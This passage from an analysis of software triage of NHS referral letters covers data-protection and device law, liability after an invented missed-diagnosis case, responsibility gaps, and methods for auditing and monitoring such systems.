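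Even with a valid ground, the hospital must tell patients about the decision, let them put their case, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the outcome. A letter that says only "your referral has been graded routine" would not tell patients that software had made the decision or that they could ask for a person to review it.

The right to human intervention helps a patient who knows that the hospital has rejected their referral, but it helps much less when the software gives a referral too low a priority, because the patient may not know there is anything to object to.

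### Scotland and the European Union

UK data protection law and the 2002 device regulations apply in Scotland, but the conditions for e-RS do not, because Scottish GPs use SCI Gateway. DCB0129 and DCB0160 are English standards, so they do not apply either. A Scottish health board therefore needs its own safety process for triage software, and NHS Lothian's reply about its AI systems suggests that boards may not always have one.

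The EU did not adopt the UK's relaxation of the rules on automated decisions. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, still describes a right not to be subject to such decisions, with exceptions for consent, contracts and legal authority. The difference is small for referral letters because both the UK and the EU place extra restrictions on health data.

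EU device law is stricter. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into Class IIa or higher, which requires an independent assessment. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the European Commission has proposed lower classes for some medical software, so the gap may narrow.

The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs a third-party assessment. Makers of high-risk systems will have to design them so that people can oversee them properly, but this duty does not apply yet. The Act also lists the triage of emergency patients as high-risk, but not the triage of referral letters. The Act does not bind an NHS hospital in England or Scotland, but a supplier that sells the same product in the EU will have to comply with it there.

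## Who is answerable when no clinician has read the letter?

Suppose the GP of the 58-year-old woman with swollen knuckles marks her referral urgent. The trust's software gives "routine" a score of 0.96, above the trust's threshold of 0.95, and records the referral as routine in the patient administration system. No clinician opens the letter. The woman waits 40 weeks to see a rheumatologist, who diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis and finds joint damage that earlier treatment would probably have prevented.

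In this invented case, the problem began with the patient's scanned blood results. Until an update in the spring, the software sent any letter with an unreadable attachment to a clinician. After the update, it treated an unreadable file as if the GP had attached nothing. The supplier mentioned the change in its release notes, but nobody at the trust tested the new version on a letter with a scan.

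| Party | What it owed her | What it knew | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP | A careful assessment and a clear referral | Her symptoms and blood results | Could have challenged the downgrade, if anyone had reported it |
| Trust | Safe care once it had taken on the referral | That nobody would read letters above the threshold | Could have had a clinician read every downgrade |
| Named consultant | Disputed | The approved rules, but nothing about her | Could have objected to the rules |
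| Manager responsible for the automation | Competent running of the system | That a new version was in use | Could have held back the update until someone tested it |
| Clinical safety officer | A competent assessment of the hazards | That unread attachments were a hazard in the old version | Could have insisted on a new assessment |
| Supplier | Possibly a duty of care | That the update changed how the software handled scans | Could have tested the change and warned the trust directly |
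| NHS England | Probably no legal duty to her individually | That trusts had to triage faster with no new money | Could have set clearer rules on what software may decide |

The GP did most things right, but mentioning the woman's looser stools in a letter to a joint service did not arrange for anyone to investigate them. If she turned out to have bowel cancer as well, the GP would bear more responsibility, whether or not a clinician had read the letter.

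### The trust's duty of care

She would almost certainly bring her claim against the trust. Under vicarious liability, an employer is normally liable for its employees' carelessness, so the trust would have to answer for a careless manager or safety officer. It cannot be vicariously liable for the software, because software is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong.

The fullest guidance on such claims is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026), a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice. It sets out how existing law would apply to accidental harm from AI. The statement does not bind judges, but Mishcon de Reya predicts in *AI and liability* (2026) that they will find it persuasive. 4 Pump Court, a set of barristers' chambers, notes in *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce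 Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) that few cases have yet reached the courts. No English court appears to have ruled on software that triaged a referral letter.

A hospital also has a "non-delegable" duty to its patients, meaning it remains responsible for their safe treatment even if it hands the work to someone else. The taskforce applied this duty to AI only in the final version of its statement, giving the example of a trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. According to *AI liability*, an article by the law firm A&O Shearman, the trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even after taking all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has taken responsibility for. Triage determines when that care begins, so the same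 argument probably covers it.

Not all lawyers expect such claims to be so simple. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) considers a clinician who reasonably relied on a tool that gave a wrong answer. The defendant will argue that the claim must fail because nobody was negligent, and the patient may then have to claim against the developer. The non-delegable duty traditionally made hospitals liable for careless contractors, but software can't be careless in the way a person can. A court may therefore have to decide whether a wrong output is enough for liability or whether the patient must also prove that a person was careless.

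The choice between these rules matters most for a trust that has done everything properly. The invented hospital's software misfiles 150 urgent letters a year, against about 510 for clinicians working alone. If a wrong output is enough to make the trust liable, it owes compensation to every one of those 150 patients who is harmed as a result, but if patients have to prove carelessness and the system was well tested, they might all get nothing. Neither rule reduces the trust's liability because it avoided 360 or so other mistakes, since courts consider what should have happened to the individual patient.

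### Negligence without a professional's judgement

English courts usually judge a doctor by the test from two cases, Bolam and Bolitho. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way, provided their opinion stands up to logical analysis. Here no doctor made a decision about the woman, so there is no decision to compare with the practice of other doctors.

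Her lawyers could instead attack the decision to stop reading letters. A&O Shearman report that the taskforce thinks a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's outputs is likely to be negligent. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises in its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* that AI should not replace clinical judgement "unless explicitly authorised otherwise", and that clinicians should check AI results before making a clinical decision. A trust that had ignored this advice, the national guidance on clinical review and perhaps data protection law would struggle to find a responsible body of opinion to support it.

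That could change if the evidence improves. The taskforce suggests that a radiologist might one day be negligent for not using a program that is good at finding tumours. A trust with strong results from its own letters could similarly argue that automatic triage was the safer practice. Until then, the studies of urgency classifiers would mostly support the patient's case.

A simpler approach would be to compare the software's answer with what a competent person doing the job would have done. Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust, decided by the Supreme Court in 2018, is a useful precedent. A receptionist in an emergency department told a man with a head injury that he would wait four to five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage. The court held the trust liable and judged the receptionist by the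 standard of a reasonably competent, well-informed receptionist. A trust therefore can't escape its duty by giving a safety-critical task to someone without clinical training. It is an open question whether a judge would extend that reasoning to a task given to software instead of a person.

The woman's lawyers may not need any of these arguments. The trust installed an update to a safety-critical system without testing it, which looks like ordinary carelessness by identifiable people.

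### Proving that the mistake caused the damage

She must also show that careful triage would, more likely than not, have spared her joints. If earlier treatment would have given her only a 40% chance of avoiding the damage, she would normally get no compensation for that damage, even though she lost a real chance.

The trust might argue that a consultant could also have graded the letter routine, since specialists often disagree. This argument is weak here because the unread report showed an antibody common in rheumatoid arthritis. It would be stronger for a vague letter with no blood results.

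The taskforce sees no reason in principle why the "material contribution to damage" rule should not apply to AI. Mishcon de Reya explain that the rule helps a claimant when several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no one breach was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The claimant then has to show only that a party's breach contributed materially to the damage. This could help a patient if the supplier, the trust and the GP had all made mistakes and each blamed the delay on the others.

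An expert could produce some of the evidence by running the patient's letter through the same version of the software twice, once with the blood results readable and once without, to see whether the answer changed. That works only if someone has kept the old version. NHS Resolution advises trusts to record which tools and versions were in use at a given time. If a trust should have kept such records and did not, the court may judge the patient's evidence generously and the trust's critically. Mandagere traces this principle to Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company (2010).

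### The supplier, and who pays

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for injuries caused by defective products, without proof of carelessness. But it generally covers AI only as part of a physical product, so it probably does not cover a triage program that the trust uses over the internet, though it may cover a scanner with built-in AI.

The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes to change this. The commission, which advises Parliament on law reform, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. Under its proposals, software and AI systems would count as products, however the supplier delivers them. In cases that are exceptionally hard to prove, the court would presume a defect unless the producer showed otherwise. The commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and the law would change only if Parliament then acted on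 it. EU member states have until this month to apply a directive that treats software as a product, according to Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*.

Until the law changes, the woman would have to show that the supplier was negligent. The taskforce thinks the maker of an AI tool for reading scans may owe patients a duty of care if it should have known that harmful errors were likely and that radiologists would struggle to spot them. Such a duty is also more likely if the company issues updates to fix safety risks. On that reasoning, the supplier that changed how its program handled scans is a plausible defendant. But it could reply that it sold the program for use with a clinician checking its answers, and that the trust removed the check.

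The company behind a general-purpose language model is harder to hold liable, because it could hardly have foreseen every use of its model. A trust that built its own triage tool on such a model might therefore have to bear the cost alone.

Public money would probably pay for a successful claim. NHS trusts in England belong to the Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts, a state indemnity scheme. According to NHS Resolution, it handles the claim and meets the cost, while the trust remains the legal defendant. The scheme covers care involving AI, including pilots and cases where staff use AI outside approved processes. Contributions are lower for trusts with fewer and cheaper claims, which gives trusts some financial reason to avoid mistakes. General practice has its own state scheme.

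A trust that compensates a patient can try to recover the money from the supplier. The best route is an indemnity in the contract, which is a promise by the supplier to cover specified losses. Without one, the trust can seek a contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but only if the supplier was also liable to the patient for the same damage, which is uncertain. Some contracts instead make the trust carry the supplier's risk, and NHS Resolution warns that trusts that agree to this may take on additional liability. The patient can claim against the trust whatever the contract says, but its terms affect how much a supplier stands to lose by releasing an untested update.

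### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does if they could predict and control it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias points out that a machine that learns from examples may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. He argues that it would then be unjust to blame either of them, so society must give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm.

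A triage classifier can fit this description. Nobody at the Dutch clinics chose to treat "collegial regards" as a sign of fibromyalgia, and if that signal had sent a patient to the wrong queue, it would be hard to say who was to blame. But a trust can know that its software will misread some letters even if it cannot predict which ones, so it can answer for its decision to let those mistakes go unchecked.

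The woman's case has a different gap. Every step was predictable, but each person knew or controlled only part of what went wrong. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, when writing about officials in large organisations.

People can also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When a highly automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots misjudged the confusing situation that followed. In a 2024 article, Tom Lawton and colleagues applied a similar idea to medicine, warning that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks"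 for AI. A doctor who must approve a program's recommendation may take the legal blame for a mistake that the program's design made hard to catch.

Removing the clinician from triage may not solve this, because the nearest humans are then the GP, who is still caring for the patient, and any consultant named on the outcome letter.

People often argue that there is no gap in accountability because the organisation remains answerable. This is largely right for compensation, at least where the patient can prove her case. The trust can't blame the software, and a state scheme covers its liability. This is better than requiring her to work out which of six parties was at fault.

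But compensation comes years later and does not repair her joints. To claim it, she also has to know that something went wrong. The hospital told her that her referral was routine and she waited like other routine patients, so she may conclude that the NHS is slow. Trusts have a legal duty to be open with patients about serious safety incidents, but someone at the hospital has to recognise the incident first. The rheumatologist who meets her after 40 weeks has no particular reason to look up how the software graded her letter.

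An organisation can also compensate a patient without explaining what went wrong. "The system classified your referral as routine" doesn't tell her why. She would want to know that the software never read her blood results, that an update caused this, and who has checked the other letters with scans. To tell her, someone has to understand the system and have a duty to find out.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents, depending on the group, thought the current law on liability was insufficient or had gaps. Among patients and the public, 75% chose "insufficient", while 62% of industry respondents thought that existing laws work in most cases but leave some uncertainty. People chose whether to respond, so these figures may not reflect national opinion. Respondents disagreed about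 whether the provider, the clinician or the manufacturer should be primarily liable.

### GPs who fear the blame

GPs told HSSIB's investigators in 2026 that the new referral arrangements could push risk onto them. Several worried that a specialist would decline to see a patient despite the GP's serious concerns, and that the patient would then come to harm. They felt "liable" because the patient was still under their care. HSSIB describes one case in which a GP faced a legal challenge that they "should have done more".

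Some GPs had assumed that every reply came from a consultant, and were anxious when they learned that resident doctors wrote some of them. A reply from software would presumably worry them more. Specialists also worried that they might be held responsible for advice about patients they had never examined and whose full records they could not open.

In *General Practitioners*, a ministerial written answer in the House of Lords, Merron (2026) states that GPs "remain professionally and legally accountable for their clinical decisions", including decisions to refer. It is reasonable that the woman's GP should answer for deciding to refer her and for the letter's contents. But the trust decided to put her in the routine queue, and the GP could not have challenged that decision without knowing about it.

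The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, told HSSIB that the new arrangements do not change doctors' professional obligations and that doctors must work within the limits of their competence. Under the GMC's 2024 definition, a doctor refers a patient by arranging for another professional "or a service" to take over some or all of the patient's care, so a hospital department can take over care without a particular doctor doing so. If software puts the patient on a waiting list, the GP can reasonably say that the service has taken over the patient's joint problem. If the software sends the letter back, nobody has taken over the care, and the GP is left with a patient whose needs may exceed the GP's skills.

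State indemnity addresses only part of these fears. It covers damages for negligence, but it does not generally cover a doctor's defence in a GMC investigation.

### The named consultant

In its April 2026 letter, NHS England promised GPs that requests for referral or advice "will receive a response from a named consultant". It allowed an exception for local models that provide timely specialist assessment with "clear accountability and oversight from a named consultant". In May, a minister went slightly further, telling Parliament that a named consultant was to review the requests clinically, subject to the same exception (Smyth, 2026, *Patient Choice Schemes*).

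NHS England's technical guidance is looser, calling for a "consultant-led, multi-professionally delivered clinical review". HSSIB treats this as a change in expectations, and clinicians were concerned about what it meant for legal responsibility.

A consultant who reviews a referral has to open it, but one who signs the response could do so without reading the letter, and one who leads a team may never see it. Each change of wording makes it easier to attach a consultant's name to a decision the consultant knew nothing about. All the versions still call for clinical review or specialist assessment by somebody, and none plainly allows a consultant to oversee software that works without any clinician reading the letters.

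It can be reasonable to hold someone accountable for letters they have never opened. Consultants already answer in part for patients whom their trainees see, and hospital laboratories release many normal blood results automatically under rules that senior staff have approved. But a trainee can recognise a difficult case and ask for help, and laboratory staff regularly test their machines on samples with known values. Triage software has no such safeguards unless the trust builds them in.

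A consultant could fairly answer for how the software performs if they helped to set its rules, regularly saw its errors and could switch it off. They would also need scheduled time for this, which many consultants do not have even for giving advice. The woman's consultant could then be criticised for allowing an untested update, but not for misjudging her letter, which they never assessed. Without those powers, a consultant is responsible in name only and is likely to become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

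### A named owner

A trust could close much of the gap by making one person in each specialty responsible for the software's triage decisions. This person should be a clinician, because the mistakes that matter are clinical, and should be able to stop the software without asking permission. They should also approve every update before it goes live. In the invented case, the manager, the safety officer and the supplier each had a reason to think somebody else had checked the new version.

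The owner should not be blamed for lacking things that only the trust's board can provide, such as staff and money. Similarly, the national commission on AI in healthcare recommended that contracts set out what the manufacturer and the provider must each do, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight", according to HTN. It also wants the government to bring health organisations together to make sure that patients have redress when care falls below a reasonable standard, though this recommendation does not create a new right to compensation.

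### Notice to the GP and the patient

Patients have asked to know when AI is involved in their care. In the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission's deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, says patients also want AI to support clinicians, not replace them, and want clear accountability if things go wrong.

A general notice on the trust's website would not have helped the woman. This one might have:

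> A computer program read your GP's letter and placed you in the routine queue, although your GP had asked for an urgent appointment. No clinician has read the letter yet. The program found no blood results. If you think this is wrong, or your symptoms get worse, you can call this number and a clinician will read your referral within two working days.

The sentence about blood results matters most, because the GP knew the results were attached and would have spotted the error at once. The trust would have to send the notice directly to the practice, because e-RS doesn't alert GPs when a hospital has responded. The trust should also make the notices for downgraded and returned letters stand out, since a busy practice will soon stop reading hundreds of messages that only confirm what the GP asked for.

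### A route of challenge

In its April letter, NHS England calls for "a clear route for referral" when a GP has received advice but is still concerned. The same should apply when software has lowered a patient's priority. Running the referral letter through the same program again would be pointless. A clinician should read it, preferably before seeing the software's answer, and reply to both the GP and the patient. HSSIB's interim chief executive also calls for "easy routes to raise concerns" in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026).

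Rereading letters when patients or their GPs object takes staff time. If there were objections for 2% of the patients marked routine, rereading their letters would take about 146 hours a year at the invented hospital, as long as checking a random 2% sample. If there were objections for 20%, rereading would take ten times as long and the trust would lose much of the time it had hoped to save, which might tempt it to make the telephone number hard to find.

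The patients least likely to chase a delayed reply are also the least likely to challenge a triage decision, so a right to challenge can't replace the trust's own checks. GPs could, however, challenge decisions on their patients' behalf.

### A record of reasons

For every letter, the trust should store the software version, the files the software fetched, any it could not read, the score, the threshold and the rule that produced the outcome. NHS Resolution recommends clear audit trails, including the reasons for following or overriding an AI recommendation. When nobody has considered the recommendation, there are no human reasons to record, so the automatic log has to be more detailed.

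A triage decision is easy to explain if the software applies fixed rules. A classifier can list the words that most affected its score, but a list such as "knees, OA, regards" would not mean much to a patient. A language model can write a fluent explanation, but it may not describe what produced the model's answer. The trust should therefore keep the sentences the model cited from the letter and the criterion it applied, so a clinician can check whether the sentences justify applying that criterion.

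For the woman with swollen knuckles, the most useful entry would have been "one attachment received, none read". With that, the trust could have found the cause in minutes and searched for every other patient whose scan the software had skipped since the spring.

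## How should such a system be audited?

A trust can use a good log to explain a known mistake, but it needs an audit to find the mistakes nobody has noticed and estimate how many there are.

There seems to be no published method for auditing software that triages referral letters, but two documents come close. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a general procedure for auditing medical AI. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024) covers DERM, a program that examines images of skin lesions. DERM is approved to rule out cancer without a dermatologist's review, although in early deployments a dermatologist checked every result.

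### Listing the failures to look for

Liu and colleagues begin an audit by identifying what the software is for and how it could fail. The auditors score each possible failure for severity and frequency, then combine the scores to decide what to examine first. In an audit of a program for detecting hip fractures on X-rays, both scores ran from 1 to 4.

On that scale, sending a sore knee to the wrong clinic might score 1 for severity and 4 for frequency, while missing an inflamed artery might score 4 for severity and 1 for frequency. Both multiply to 4, though the first mistake wastes an appointment and the second can blind someone. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the combined score as a measure of safety. They also advise listing events so severe that they should never happen. For referral letters, these might include recording a decision under the wrong patient's name, or returning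 a letter that describes a listed sign of cancer.

### The parallel run

For a few months before launch, the trust should run the software in parallel with its clinicians, as NHS Lothian did when it tested RITA. The software should triage every new letter, and the clinicians should not see its answers. It should use the hospital's own e-RS connection, because a test on a prepared set of old letters would skip the steps that fetch attachments and match patients.

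Routine triage decisions are a poor standard for judging the software because clinicians often disagree. Two clinicians from the right specialty should instead grade each letter in a random sample without seeing the software's decision, the original triage decision or each other's grade. A third clinician should settle disagreements. If two neighbouring grades both seem reasonable, the panel should accept both, but it must decide this before seeing the software's decision.

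The auditors should also score the hospital's everyday triage against the panel, because without a local figure for human accuracy the trust cannot know whether the software would make its patients safer. Liu and colleagues point out that health services rarely monitor how accurate people are at a particular task, with exceptions such as the UK's screening programmes for breast cancer and diabetic eye disease.

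At the hypothetical hospital, where 3% of letters are urgent, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 90 urgent ones. If the software caught 95% of those, its true sensitivity could be between roughly 88% and 98%. If two readers each spent five minutes on every letter, they would need 500 hours in total.

A low average error rate can also hide a dangerous weakness. The hip program was wrong in 2.5% of all cases, but it was wrong in half of the cases where the patient already had abnormal bones or joints. A trust should break its results down by specialty and by patients' age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and need for an interpreter. It should also compare results for different types of letter, such as scanned and typed letters, or letters from different GP practices.

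Auditors need to sample extra letters from small patient groups. If one patient in ten needs an interpreter, the sample of 3,000 contains only about nine urgent letters from that group, and the difference between one miss and two could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues treat subgroup results as tentative findings that auditors must confirm in a larger sample.

### How many letters are enough?

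If the software under-triages a share p of all letters, the chance that a random sample of n letters contains no under-triaged ones is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit, the highest rate at which such a sample would still occur at least one time in twenty. For small rates, this limit is very close to 3/n.

If an audit of 300 letters finds none that were under-triaged, it shows only that the under-triage rate is probably below 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 letters, again with none under-triaged. One under-triaged letter in a sample of n letters raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so a trust that found one among 3,000 could claim only a rate below 1.6 in 1,000.

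This assumes that the readers never miss an urgent letter. If they recognise 83% of urgent letters, as the rheumatologist in the Canadian audit did, the trust needs a clean sample of about 3,600 letters to make the same claim. It also needs a separate sample for each specialty, because a clean result in orthopaedics is not evidence about cardiology.

### Test letters with planted dangers

Some of the worst dangers are too rare to appear in a random sample, so auditors have to write them into test letters. They can take real letters, remove the patients' details and make one change at a time.

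| Planted change | What the software should do |
|---|---|
| New headache and pain on chewing, in the last line of a letter about stiff shoulders | Treat it as an emergency |
| Severe anaemia, shown only on a scanned blood report | Flag it, or pass the letter to a clinician if it can't read the scan |
| "Routine" ticked, but sudden loss of vision described | Override the tick |
| "No weight loss" changed to "weight loss" | Notice the new symptom |
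| An attachment that will not open | Pass the letter to a clinician |
| An NHS number that belongs to someone else | Stop and alert office staff |
| A different sex, ethnicity or tone, with the same medical facts | Make the same decision, unless the change matters medically |

Liu and colleagues call this adversarial testing. They cite a program for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays that researchers could mislead with the left and right markers and the position of the patient's shoulders. Auditors can run such tests without the program's code if they can submit new cases and see the answers. Liu and colleagues think developers should provide a way to do this.

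The trust should not show its test letters to the supplier, who could adjust the software to pass them. Software that catches 100 out of 100 planted emergencies could still miss up to 3% of similar letters.

### Starting with decisions that can do little harm

At launch, the trust should limit both which patients the software handles and what it may do. A cautious start would let it accept referrals into a clinic at the urgency the GP requested, while clinicians still made every decision to downgrade a referral or return it to the GP. Clinicians would also check every automated decision within a day or two, before a mistake could do much harm.

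NHS England's dermatology paper describes one way to withdraw such checks. Specialists can check every case at first, then an agreed number of the cases that the software marks as harmless. A hospital may skip the first stage if it already has good evidence from a similar population. No such evidence exists yet for letter triage, so a trust should not skip that stage.

The trust should write its stopping rules before launch. After launch, managers will have reassigned the clinicians' time, and the trust will be strongly tempted to explain away a bad result. Liu and colleagues recommend "hard stop" thresholds, minimum levels of performance agreed in advance. If the software falls below one, the hospital immediately stops using it.

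### Sampling the letters nobody reads

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) write in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that radiologists normally check quality by looking for discrepancies in reports, which they can't do if no radiologist has read the X-ray. Letter triage without human review would have the same problem. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the software classifies as normal.

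A small sample may well contain no mistakes. If the software under-triages 150 of 100,000 letters, the chance that a random sample of 100 letters contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.0015)^100, or about 14%. If auditors draw a sample of this size every month, there is about a one in six chance that they will draw no under-triaged letters in a year.

It helps to sample more heavily where mistakes are likelier or more harmful. Suppose the 87,450 letters that the invented hospital's software does not mark as urgent fall into three groups, and clinicians reread 600 from each over a year:

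| Software's decision | Letters a year | Urgent patients missed | Misses expected in 600 letters | Letters each sampled letter represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to the GP | 3,600 | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| Routine, with a borderline score | 12,000 | 60 | 3 | 20 |
| Routine, with a confident score | 71,850 | 54 | 0.45 | about 120 |

These 1,800 letters should contain nine or ten misses, compared with about three in a simple random sample of the same size. At five minutes each, they take 150 hours to read.

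The auditors must then weight the results, because they deliberately chose risky letters. Suppose they find six misses among the returned letters, three among the borderline ones and one among the confident ones. If they ignored the weights, they would estimate about 490 missed patients a year from ten misses in 1,800 letters. With the weights, the estimate is (6 × 6) + (3 × 20) + (1 × 120), or 216.

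The true figure is 150, so the estimate is still fairly inaccurate. If the auditors had found no misses among the confident letters, the estimate would have been 96. The typical error is nearly 90 patients either way, about the same as with a simple random sample. The main benefit of this design is that it gives the auditors three times as many real mistakes to learn from. They should still check the confident letters, because even if a sample of 600 contained no misses, there could be about 360 missed patients in that group.

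The auditors should also measure the readers' accuracy, because people who rarely find a mistake tend to stop looking. They can do this by mixing planted letters in with the real ones without telling the readers which are planted. If the readers catch 40 of 50 planted emergencies, the auditors should divide the estimated number of misses by 0.8.

### How quickly a sample reveals a decline

The dermatology paper calculates how many lesions a hospital would need to recheck. It uses the negative predictive value, which here is the share of lesions cleared of melanoma that are actually free of it. This was 99.8% for DERM and 98.9% for dermatologists examining patients in person, so the paper suggests a minimum of 99%. A sample of 660 lesions would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 99.8% to below 99%.

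In simulations where the value fell to 98%, checks every three months took an average of 109 days to detect the change, and checks every six months took 280 days. The paper suggests starting with a check every four months, then perhaps moving to every six months or every year.

A trust should not apply the 99% minimum to referral letters. At the invented hospital, that minimum would allow the software to miss about 875 of the 3,000 urgent patients each year, compared with about 510 for clinicians working alone. A much smaller decline would take a larger sample to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that missed patients had doubled from 150 to 300 a year, clinicians would have to reread roughly 7,000 letters, which would take nearly 600 hours. The trust therefore needs other ways to notice a decline.

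### Following what happens to patients

The trust can use NHS numbers to link letters graded routine to the patients' later outcomes. Each type of outcome is recorded after a different delay and has its own bias.

| Later event | Likely delay | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician agrees to upgrade the referral | Days to months | Depends on the patient or GP asking |
| The GP refers the patient again for the same problem | Weeks to months | Some GPs give up, and others refer to a different hospital |
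| Emergency admission | Days to months | Many admissions have nothing to do with the referral |
| Cancer diagnosis | Months to years | Some cancers gave no sign in the letter, and patients with more tests have more cancers found |

A raw count of emergency admissions would not be very sensitive to bad triage. If 2% of the patients marked routine normally have an emergency admission within three months, that is about 1,750 admissions a year. Another 50 caused by bad triage would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The auditors should look for admissions related to the problem in the letter, and compare their rate with the rate among similar patients before the system was launched.

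A bad outcome does not prove that the triage was wrong. Clinicians should reread the original letter, mixed in with letters about patients who did well, without knowing any patient's outcome. Otherwise hindsight will make faint warning signs look obvious.

An audit can lack much of the data it needs, as happened with DERM, the skin cancer software. *Committee discussion* from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines, describes company data on 85,955 lesions that DERM assessed between April 2020 and November 2023. Only 27,747 of these, about a third, were hospital cases assessed by a recent version of the software and had final outcomes that the committee could use. The gaps may be larger for referral letters, because a patient in a twelve-month queue has no specialist diagnosis until the end of it, and the hospital may have changed the software several times by then.

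One hospital in the dermatology paper planned to text patients six months after discharge to ask whether they needed another assessment. A trust could do the same for patients whose referrals the software returned. It would still need to telephone some of those who didn't answer, including people who don't use a mobile phone or read English easily.

### Monitoring for drift

Software can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because the letters and patients change, a problem called drift. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. None performed as stably as its earlier tests had suggested. In all four, the confidence scores became less reliable, often before other changes were detectable. A confidence threshold that was safe at launch may therefore become unsafe.

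Outcomes arrive too late to give an early warning. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, recommends watching for changes in the software's inputs, predictions and confidence in the meantime. For referral letters, the trust could chart these every week:

- the shares of letters that the software marks urgent, returns or passes to a clinician
- the average confidence score
- the share of attachments it cannot read
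- the length and layout of the letters

It should chart them by specialty, GP practice and patient group, because the overall figures can stay steady while one group's results get worse.

Hospitals can use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart to detect small changes that last. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists it among the methods researchers have used to monitor medical AI. The invented hospital's software normally marks about 12.5% of letters as urgent. The chart starts at zero, and each week the hospital adds

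12.5 − this week's percentage − 0.5

and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. Subtracting 0.5 stops small random variations from building up. Suppose the percentage falls to 11% after several practices adopt a new template. One such week would not be very unusual, but the total rises by 1 each week, so an alarm set at 3 sounds in the third week.

An alarm is a reason for staff to read some letters and find out whether the software is wrong, since there may just be fewer urgent patients in August. A simpler chart, counting the letters passed to clinicians because of an unreadable attachment, would have revealed the fault that delayed the woman with swollen knuckles, because the count would have dropped to zero.

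### Re-testing after every change

The trust should rerun the planted letters, and perhaps 1,000 past letters that a panel has graded, whenever someone changes the model, the prompt, a threshold or the software that reads scans. A new version can correct 20 mistakes and make 20 others, leaving the overall score unchanged. The auditors should therefore list every letter whose decision has changed and have a clinician read them all, which takes an afternoon for 30 letters.

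A larger change, such as a new language model, needs another parallel run. If another company hosts the model, the contract should prevent that company from changing the version without notice. The trust can also run a few test letters through the system every night to check that the answers have not changed.

GP practices won't always announce new templates, so the software should pass letters with an unfamiliar layout to a clinician. The auditors can then add examples of that layout to their test set before the software triages such letters without human review.

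### What the log must hold

NHS Digital requires a log for unattended actions in e-RS but lets the trust decide most of what it contains. The log should contain enough information for someone outside the project to reconstruct any decision.

| Log entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Referral number, e-RS version number and time of each step | Did the software read an old version of the letter? |
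| Patient details on the letter and on the matched record | Was it the right patient? |
| Copies of all files, and a list of any it could not read | Did it have the blood results? |
| The text and facts it extracted | Did it lose a "no" or a decimal point? |
| Versions of the model, prompt, rules and settings | Had an update changed its behaviour? |
| Original output, score, threshold, rule applied and sentences cited | Why did it choose "routine"? |
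| Outcome sent, the reply from e-RS and the appointment booked | Did the decision reach the booking system? |
| Notices, objections and any change by a member of staff, with the reason | Did anyone challenge or correct it? |

Every few months, the auditors should pick 20 old decisions and try to reconstruct them. They need the original output because a language model may give a different answer when they run it again.

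The log should also account for every letter. If 400 arrive in a day, the numbers accepted, returned, passed to clinicians and still waiting must add up to 400. If the hospital's own system shows only 396, somebody should look for the other four that day. Otherwise a referral could sit untouched in e-RS until it drops off the worklist.

### Why incident reports are not enough

HSSIB's 2026 investigation found that Learn from Patient Safety Events, the national system for reporting patient safety incidents, has no category for e-RS, advice and guidance or the single point of access. Investigators had to search the free text for phrases such as "advice and guidance", and they could not be sure that the 25 relevant reports they found were the only ones. The search would have missed a report containing only "long delay before neurology replied", for example.

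General practices also report too few incidents. Staff told HSSIB that the national reporting system is hard to access and doesn't connect to their local ones, and that they don't always recognise an incident. Practices have not traditionally made reporting a priority. Under-reporting is a particular problem for referral triage because the GP is often the first to learn that a patient has got worse while waiting.

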